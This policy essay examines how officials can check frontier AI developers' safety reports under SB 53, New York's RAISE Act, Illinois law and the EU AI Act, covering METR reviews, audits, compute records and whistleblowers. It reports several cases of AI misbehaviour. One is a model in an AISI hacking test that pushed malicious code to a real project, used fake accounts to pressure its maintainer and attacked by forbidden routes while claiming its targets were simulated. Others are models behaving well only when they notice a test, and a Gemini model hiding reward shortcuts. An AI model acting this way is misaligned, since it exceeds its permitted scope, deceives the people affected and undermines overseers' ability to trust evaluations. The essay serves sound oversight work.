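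An incident in July 2026 illustrates this uncertainty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could hack, giving them internet access and removing their usual cybersecurity safeguards. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

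XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

A smaller test could easily have missed this behaviour. Someone who examined only five of those 43 runs, chosen at random, would have had a 29 percent chance of finding no unsanctioned action and an 88 percent chance of missing the most serious case. Some of the evidence also came from tasks that AISI had misconfigured, so that the intended solution required a network that the instructions put off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack by the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with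 these instructions. If AISI had configured the tasks correctly, it would have learned less about how the model responds when a prohibition blocks the solution.

AISI researchers then recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why the model had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the team found similar results in models from other companies.

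Because the model's answers differed from its actions, the choice of test can determine what a developer reports. A company that only questioned Mythos 5 about such situations might have reported that the model understood when it would harm real people, while one that let it act would have reported attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any alarming result by saying the model knew the situation wasn't real.

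Good results are just as hard to interpret. Newer models showed far less of this behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. Both organisations had studied the incident closely, and a government official reading a one-page summary would be less able to decide between these explanations.

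Developers can also change their minds about what a result means. Anthropic wrote to Congress that Claude's break-ins during an outside evaluator's tests were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which had left the models connected to the internet. The company later retreated from this explanation, according to criticisms by Nathan Calvin of Encode summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The letter had described the setting accurately, but this later judgement makes its explanation of the models' conduct doubtful.

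### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document covering February to July, in August 2026. It gives the public a rare view of the kind of assessment behind the confidential summaries that Cal OES receives. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument for that rating as eight claims. Anthropic held, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would cause little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably contain several kinds of misalignment. It also thought it "very unlikely" that a model had severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere.

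Anthropic supported this last claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it had trained the current models, and its alignment assessment, which examines how a model behaves. Each argument alone led Anthropic only to "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they have different weaknesses. When two arguments each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 4 percent if their errors are independent, but still 20 percent if the same flaw would defeat both.

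Models may behave well only when they notice a test, which would distort both Anthropic's current assessment and its experience with earlier models. Anthropic listed the possibility that such awareness is more common than it believes among the limitations of its argument. METR (2026) had already raised the problem in March, in a review of Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with that report was that the model's awareness of being evaluated may have weakened the alignment assessment.

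On 20 October, three METR researchers published their review of the August report's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. During Anthropic's check, METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but didn't change its conclusions. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access, and expected different terms in future.

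METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But METR based that view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities can quickly become outdated as developers make models more capable. It also depends heavily on the tests used to measure those capabilities, and Anthropic's models had already saturated some of them. A safeguard that reliably blocked dangerous actions would give more lasting reassurance, but METR did not find the evidence for Anthropic's safeguards strong enough to support the conclusion.

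METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. This criticism is more serious than a complaint about missing detail, because readers have little reason to believe a finding of low risk if the same methods would have produced it even when the risk was higher.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. A company then reports a low risk, using a method that always gives this answer when the risk is low but also gives it in 80 percent of cases when the risk is high. The official should now put the chance of high risk at:

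(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.08

The report lowers the official's estimate from 10 percent to 8 percent. If the method missed only 10 percent of high-risk cases, the estimate would fall to about 1 percent. Both reports could contain the same sentence about low risk, so the official would need to know the method's error rate to decide how much weight to give it. Nobody knows that rate for current assessments of misalignment.

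The internal version that METR read contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public got a more reassuring picture because Anthropic left out relevant facts it had, not because its testing was poor. A regulator with a right to the full text would have seen the examples too, but SB 53 doesn't expressly give Cal OES that right.

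### What more access changed

METR soon examined another part of the same report more closely. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D.

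METR had far more evidence than an ordinary reader, but could still say only that a crossing was plausible. METR explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Better access helped METR dispute Anthropic's reading of the evidence, but didn't provide the missing methods.

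Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But readers who can't see the redacted evidence have to trust METR's judgment of it, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

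METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all three of its 2026 reviews of these two sections, published in May, October and November. But in the May and October reviews, it found that Anthropic's evidence did not justify the stated level of confidence. Anthropic is an unusual case because it invited this criticism, and three reviews of one company can't show how common the problem is.

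In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used tests of dangerous capabilities to argue that their models were safe. The models often appeared to score well on tests related to biological weapons and hacking, and the companies usually did not explain why such results indicated safety. He also argued that the companies put too little effort into drawing out their models' full capabilities, and published too little for outsiders to judge how much the tests had underestimated them. This was one critic's reading of documents from early 2025, but it fits what METR found with better access a year later.

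### Facts that come from somewhere else

Developers' reports also contain information that no capability test would produce. In October 2026, Google described a mistake it had made while training a model. It had intended to penalise the model for taking shortcuts that earned a good score without doing the task properly, but it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, the notes it produces while working on a problem.

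Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that, as a result, shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google used the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This disclosure describes an error in a training process that would have been worth reporting even without any numbers. Other developers can learn from it without trusting Google's tests of dangerous capabilities, or even knowing which ones it ran. An official could ask every other developer whether it had made the same mistake. SB 53 doesn't specifically require developers to disclose training errors, although they are easier to describe accurately than the risk of a catastrophe.

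The same case also supports the objection. If Google had counted only the shortcuts the model discussed openly, it could have reported a 61 percent improvement. Because Google also looked for shortcuts the model did not mention, the public learned that the model had become less open. The training error existed regardless of how Google tested the model, but Google needed a good test to describe the error's effect accurately.

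Anthropic's August report included several disclosures of this kind. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training, trained on misaligned behaviour during a production run and, in one case, let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources operate without monitoring. It also disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier. The discovery led it to take a less favourable view of one category of chemical and biological risk.

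Testing a model's knowledge of biology would not have revealed that a filter wasn't working. Anthropic's ability to report on its safeguards depended on how closely it monitored its own operations, and for eleven months it didn't monitor this filter closely enough. An earlier report could have described the filters incorrectly in good faith.

Incident reports have a similar weakness, because they depend on how well the developer searches its own records. To save time, Anthropic had AI agents do its first search of 141,000 test transcripts, and the agents missed a group of tests in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found that group in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and discovered in it a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

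Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The company's earlier count had been wrong because of where it looked, not because it had misjudged its models' abilities. It corrected the count because it was preparing records for an outsider.

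Better tests of a model's hacking or biology skills would not change reports of training compute, data centre locations or the rules on who may copy the model's weights.

### What readers can learn from a poor report

Outsiders can learn something from a developer's thin or missing report, but only if they expected a report in the first place. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally describes a new model and its safety tests. Google had promised the US government and international bodies that it would report such information. Fortune (2025) compared the release with those promises, and Google DeepMind responded that the model had been tested before release.

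Google later published a short model card, which an AI governance expert criticised as meagre. Fortune could then compare it with other companies' documents. Meta's card for Llama 4 was of similar length and detail. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model because the company's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks, yet OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than its older GPT-4o. Readers couldn't tell which company's model was safest, but they could see that all three were disclosing little and could question their reasons.

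This kind of comparison works best if readers know what the document should contain. They can spot a possible gap if a report gives results for hacking and biology but doesn't mention attempts to evade monitoring. If the report states only that catastrophic risk is low, they can't tell whether the company ran a test and found nothing or never ran it. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but they can still choose how specific to be about their tests.

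In public comparisons, a developer that looks hard for problems and publishes them may also appear more dangerous than one that looks less carefully. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts and Google's penalty figures gave critics material that a less candid company would not have provided. Readers have to consider how well each developer searched as well as what it found, and they can do that only if the developer describes its methods.

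Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the current debate puts too much emphasis on verifying what companies claim. She writes that their claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute. She would rather have companies and outside investigators publish much more of the evidence itself. Other developers could then try to replicate a safety method, outside scientists could form their own views, and the public could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job.

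Under Cotra's proposal, a company would have to report enough detail for others to reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. It would not have to prove that its model was safe, which nobody can yet do with confidence. METR gave this kind of detail for the Hugging Face breach by publishing an appendix on its methods, though not its code or prompts. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard that is to do when the most informative evidence is also commercially valuable or could speed up competitors.

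### Where the objection holds

The objection is strongest for conclusions about risk. A developer's conclusion that catastrophe is unlikely inherits every weakness in its tests and also depends on the developer's interpretation of the results. METR's reviews show that such a conclusion can be right even when the published argument for it is inadequate, but a government that receives only the conclusion cannot tell when this is the case.

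It also largely holds for raw test results, although an outsider can identify some of a test's weaknesses if the developer describes the tasks, tools and number of attempts. Outside tests and audits can find others, as AISI's runs did. AISI's mistakes in setting up the test show that outsiders need good methods too.

The quality of incident reports depends on how well a company detects and investigates incidents. Reports on security and governance arrangements depend on whether the company knows what its staff and systems are doing and describes this candidly. Better monitoring and inspections would improve both kinds of report even if evaluation science made no progress. Compute figures need agreed definitions and honest records.

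Officials most want to know what the next model could do, and they can't learn that from facts that don't depend on capability tests. A government could know exactly how many chips a company used, who can copy the weights and which outside systems its models have entered, and still be unable to judge whether a more capable model would cause a catastrophe. METR based its reassurance about Anthropic's July models mainly on their limited capabilities, which governments are less able to check than anything else in a report.

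## How governments can check what they are told

A large training run leaves records outside the company that carries it out, because another firm usually makes the chips, a cloud provider may rent them out, and a utility supplies the electricity. Officials can compare these records with the developer's own figures without access to the model. They still need employees or auditors to tell them whether the developer follows its safety rules, and someone to test what the model can do.

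### Chip sales, cloud bills and electricity

Governments can use chip sales records to estimate the most computing a company could have done. Suppose a manufacturer's records show that a developer bought 20,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would need about 64 days to perform 10^26 operations. If the developer reports a run of that size in 30 days, it either used other chips or made a mistake. The estimate depends on a complete list of the developer's chips, but sales records can miss some because companies rent and resell chips, and Google designs its own.

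Cloud providers bill customers for the chip time they use. A run of 10^26 operations on B200 chips at 40 percent utilisation takes about 31 million chip-hours, and a bill for that many hours would be hard to reconcile with a report of half as much computing. But the bill doesn't show what the customer did with the chips. Some cloud providers have also invested heavily in the developers they serve, which makes them less reliable sources.

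Electricity gives another ceiling:

maximum operations = (energy used ÷ power per chip) × peak speed per chip

Suppose each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A data centre that used 10 gigawatt-hours over three months could have run its chips for 5 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 4 × 10^25 operations in that time. Chips work roughly twice as fast with less precise numbers, but the total would still be below 10^26. An official could safely accept the company's word that it had not completed a run above the threshold there in those three months.

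The same method can't prove that a company did pass the threshold. A company whose data centre used 60 gigawatt-hours of electricity could have trained a model with 10^26 operations or spent the whole period answering customers' questions. To find out which, officials would need the company's job logs or other evidence from inside the data centre.

The Defense Production Act would let BIS demand records from chipmakers and cloud providers as well as developers. Biden's order made owners of large computing clusters report separately from model developers, so BIS could have compared the two sets of reports. SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar power. The law also doesn't require developers to report their training compute, so in California, records from chipmakers and cloud providers would mainly help identify companies that are covered by the law but aren't following it.

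None of these checks depends on evaluation science. They also reveal nothing about what the model can do.

### Employees who report problems

An engineer may know things that an electricity bill would not show, for example, that colleagues cut a promised two-week test to three days or that a manager removed a warning from a risk assessment.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report problems inside the company or to the authorities. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the protected employees as those responsible for assessing or managing AI risks. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must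 also provide an anonymous channel for reports.

An employee may not need evaluation science to report a violation, such as a skipped test. But if the company has broken no rule, the employee has to argue that its work is dangerous, and faces the same shortage of good evaluation methods as everyone else.

An earlier version of the bill protected contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this protection. Opponents had objected strongly to the early drafts, but the San Francisco Public Press, which published the investigation, could not establish who had obtained the changes. Senator Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson said the office could not name the people and organisations involved.

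These limits matter because the first person to notice a problem may not work on safety. In July 2026, OpenAI opened a security incident after its agents caused an outage. An engineer who repairs outages could easily see something alarming but not be responsible for assessing or managing AI risks.

Employees outside the safety teams should still have some protection, because SB 53 adds to an older law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in every industry. It protects those who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the general statute should protect an engineer who reports that a developer has broken its framework. The gap is for contractors, and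 for employees outside the safety teams who see a danger that breaks no law.

Critics of SB 53's whistleblower protections disagree about what to change. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* complains that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, and that its many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive. The commentary *More on SB 53* argues instead that California already had significant protections and that the new ones have "serious side-effects".

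### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired in autumn 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, give different reasons for the dismissals. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly what they had shared.

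The researchers dispute this. They told Huo that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

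An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still reveal more than company policy allows, so both sides could be right about some of the facts. Outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the three shared.

SB 53 probably would not have protected anything the researchers told METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. Yet much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from METR's investigation. Legislators could protect disclosures to approved evaluators who agree to keep trade secrets confidential. Companies would object to losing control over who receives their secrets, but California is already preparing to approve such evaluators.

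### Verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who check the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. California's Government Operations Agency will administer both. The table draws on the enacted texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

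| | Verification organisations (SB 813) | Registered auditors (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the agency | Application rules and criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
| How to qualify | Apply with evidence of expertise, methods and independence | Pay a fee and describe the business, its standards and its procedures |
| Who may pay | The assessed company, at market rates | The audited company, at a reasonable rate |
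| Must a company hire one? | No | Only if another law requires an audit |
| What the state receives | A yearly report on the organisation's methods and funding | Registration details and any complaints of misconduct |

SB 813 sets stricter requirements for applicants than AB 1405. The agency must consider whether an organisation employs people with enough technical expertise and can reach conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending organisations over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor cybersecurity. AB 1405 requires auditors to assign competent staff, but it doesn't require them to pass an examination before they register. Both laws require the agency to state publicly that it is not endorsing anyone or anything.

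In both cases, the company can choose and pay its own examiner. SB 813 bans payment that depends on the result, but an examiner may still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. Accounting has the same problem. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, it paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and even more for other services.

AB 1405 addresses part of the Enron problem by forbidding auditors to evaluate systems they helped design or operate. It also bars an auditor from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not look for a job at the company until they finish. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before accepting such a job, but legislators dropped that rule.

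The state will see little of what the auditors find. AB 1405 requires an auditor to give its report to the audited company, not to Cal OES or the public. SB 813's annual reports cover the verifier's methods, governance and funding rather than its clients' results. But AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, so the records would exist if an investigator subpoenaed them during that time.

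For now, verifiers may also have little mandatory work, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor. California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws, and the recommendations he announced in November would require independent testing and verification.

### Auditing without agreed standards

AI auditors have no equivalent of accounting rules for deciding whether a model is safe, so critics fear that audits will merely certify paperwork. At a legislative hearing reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacked objective standards. She warned that a registry without such standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, had also opposed the bill in a letter to the state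 Senate (BSA 2025).

The enacted laws don't fully resolve this objection. An earlier plan for SB 813, described by the California State Senate, would have created a commission to write voluntary safety standards. The final version instead requires the agency to convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help identify standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

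Even without a safety standard, auditors can usefully check whether a company does what it says it does. AB 1405 requires their reports to cover whether the company has followed its own safety protocols, where these fall within the audit's scope. Suppose a developer's rules require two managers to approve every copy of a model's weights. An auditor can pick copies at random from the access logs and look for both approvals. If staff break the rule one time in ten, a sample of 30 copies has a 96 percent chance of including at least one violation.

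Such an audit involves much more than reading the company's policy. Its results could matter in court, because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. Supporters of AB 1405 also compare these audits to financial ones. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told the hearing that businesses could not work without audited accounts. Investors rely on those accounts even though an audit doesn't assess whether a company is a good investment.

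The objection still applies to whether the rules are adequate. A developer that perfectly follows weak rules will pass, while one that sometimes breaks demanding rules will fail. If customers or officials treat a clean audit as proof of safety, they will reward the developer with weak rules. SB 813 also gives companies a legal reason to prefer a standard that is easy to meet. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

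AB 1405 usefully guards against false reassurance by requiring auditors to describe what they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. An auditor checking a hacking test might confirm that the company ran the promised number of trials, but explain that nobody knows how well the test predicts real attacks. Such a report is more honest than a certificate, and would help most if someone other than the audited company could read it.

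### Government testers and evaluators inside companies

A government can learn more about a model's abilities by testing it, as Britain's AISI did with Claude Mythos 5. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in 2024 to let the federal AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before release. California's SB 53 gives the state no right to test models.

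Government testers can repeat a company's tests to check its results and run tests the company left out. The developer doesn't pay them, and some have access to secret information about nuclear or biological weapons that a private auditor could not easily obtain. They need this information to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build such a weapon.

Testing, however, depends more on evaluation science than any other means of checking. A model may detect a government's test as easily as a company's, and officials can configure a task wrongly, as AISI did. Government results are more independent than the developer's, but not necessarily more accurate.

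Another proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom asked a group of experts whether California should require this at the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. The researchers OpenAI dismissed also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

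An evaluator who works inside a company can see things that a visiting auditor would have to reconstruct later. They could observe whether researchers start using a new model before anyone assesses it, and compare the full assessment with the summary the company sends to Cal OES. Little of this work depends on evaluation science. An inside evaluator would be particularly valuable for models that a company never releases, because outside researchers cannot test them at all.

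One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at power plants. They watch the daily work, can walk into the control room, and have detailed technical rules to apply. An AI evaluator would have far fewer rules and might rely on the company for a computer account and permission to attend meetings.

An embedded evaluator's usefulness would therefore depend on the terms of the job. If the company can end the arrangement at will or veto every report, the evaluator has good reason to soften criticism. Johnson describes conflicts of interest as one of the main problems that California's legislators face with evaluators generally. A state could reduce these conflicts by paying evaluators from a fee on all large developers, letting only a public agency remove them, and giving them a right to report serious concerns to that agency. Even then, evaluators could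 grow too close to the people they work with every day.

### What Cal OES can do with the information

Any finding still has to reach an official who understands it. In their Carnegie study of SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early choices about how to carry out "trust but verify" will shape for years how the state manages AI risks. They consider the level of detail in companies' frameworks and the triage of incident reports to be among the most important of these choices.

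The more detailed a company's framework is, the more others can verify. If the company promises only to "test models before release", an auditor can confirm that some test took place. If it names the dangers it will test for, the minimum number of attempts, the tools and the person who must approve the result, the auditor can check each of these. But more detail may lead companies to promise less, and it could help attackers. California could therefore ask for precise descriptions of procedures, such as who approves what and when, and let companies keep the workings of their safeguards confidential.

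Triage, or deciding which reports need attention first, will matter more if California widens its narrow definition of an incident. Officials can do much of this sorting without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. They can ask whether the model is still running, whether an intruder still has access to the weights, and whether other developers use the same faulty software. If the answer to any of these is yes, they should act that day. A contained incident with an unclear cause can wait for a specialist.

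The study also urges California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment "ecosystem", meaning the organisations and experts who can examine companies' claims. Cal OES needs their help because it is primarily a disaster agency that coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. It also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so it has people who know how to investigate a break-in, but judging whether a company has tested a model properly takes different skills.

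The California Council on Science and Technology, which advises the state on scientific questions, has placed its first two AI science advisers at Cal OES and the Department of Technology. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) announced the placements in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. There appears to be no public figure for how many Cal OES staff work on frontier AI, or for their budget.

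If eight large developers each sent Cal OES a summary every three months, it would receive 32 a year, which a small team could read. Checking the reasoning behind the summaries is harder. METR used three researchers to review one section of one Anthropic report, and they had far more than a summary to work from.

Hiring more specialists will be difficult because the companies want them too. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list where people who worked on the study have since moved. Michael Chen went to Cal OES, but Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the working group behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, is at OpenAI. Once the state has approved outside verifiers, Cal OES could instead hire them to examine the reports. The developers would then no longer choose who checks their work. Legislators might first have to relax the rule that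 only staff with a specific need to know may see the confidential summaries.

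## Reporting duties in New York, Illinois, the European Union and China

SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to make a developer answer questions about a report, and no right to test a model. The European Union's AI Office has both powers, and began using its power to require answers in August 2026. Chinese officials question companies and test their models before the public can use them, though mainly to control the models' output. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53 in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

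### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53.

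They also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The 2025 text, still on the New York State Senate's website, covered events such as a model acting on its own initiative or someone stealing its weights. Nobody had to be hurt, but the event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", the bill's term for a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach would have had a good chance of qualifying. The final text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead uses SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, including the conditions about death and injury, so the breach would probably have gone unreported in New York too.

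New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's alert, calls this part of "a marked departure" from SB 53. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. This trigger is clearer than California's "discovery" because a company can't delay the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion. But the shorter deadline would not have sped up OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach.

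The new office that receives the reports is a bigger change. It belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and it has several powers that Cal OES lacks:

- A developer that wants to send its summaries on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement.
- The office may pass those summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general.
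- Large developers pay the cost of running the scheme.
- They must also file a statement naming their main owners and a contact person for officials' questions, and the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.
- The office may write rules that require further reporting or publication.

The rulemaking power could matter most. The office could use it, for example, to require a short notice whenever a model breaks into an outside computer system, which would cover many of the incidents of 2026. A developer might argue in court that legislators chose a narrow definition that officials can't widen by regulation. The act's wording favours the office, since it permits additional requirements for information that would "facilitate safety and transparency" and its examples are expressly not exhaustive.

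New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's wording would make it easier for a court to reject a vague document. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The act sets no deadline for answering the office's questions and no specific penalty for ignoring them. Until the office writes rules about follow-up questions, a company could answer slowly or incompletely. The act also doesn't let the office test a model, and unlike SB 53, it has no whistleblower protections.

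### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois House passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the only US jurisdiction that requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

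The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the California definition of an incident and sets the same 72-hour deadline as New York. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The attorney general, who can sue developers, therefore learns of an incident at the same time as the agency, whereas in California the report goes to Cal OES, which may pass it on.

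Each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the section of the act that covers the framework, the transparency reports, the confidential summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor has a right to the unredacted versions of published documents and to other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

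An auditor could use this access to compare a confidential summary with the full assessment. For example, a developer's researchers might conclude that an internal model could probably disable the company's monitoring, while the summary mentions only "some remaining uncertainty about oversight". An auditor who read both documents could report that the summary was misleading, which an official who received only the summary would have no reason to suspect.

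This audit, like one under California's AB 1405, doesn't depend on evaluation science, but a developer with an undemanding framework can pass it. The act covers incident reporting in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check directly whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The act gives officials an express right only to the redacted version, so they might need a subpoena to see the rest. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

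Illinois requires incident reports, transparency reports and ownership statements from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, developers must also publish a framework and hire an auditor. The agency's first annual report is due by 1 January 2029. Developers that already publish a framework for California can probably reuse it, since the required contents are almost identical.

Other states may copy the same template. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. If they do, the narrow definition of an incident and small changes of wording in one state's law could spread to others.

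### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation on a model's training process, data, computing and energy use, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report any of these figures.

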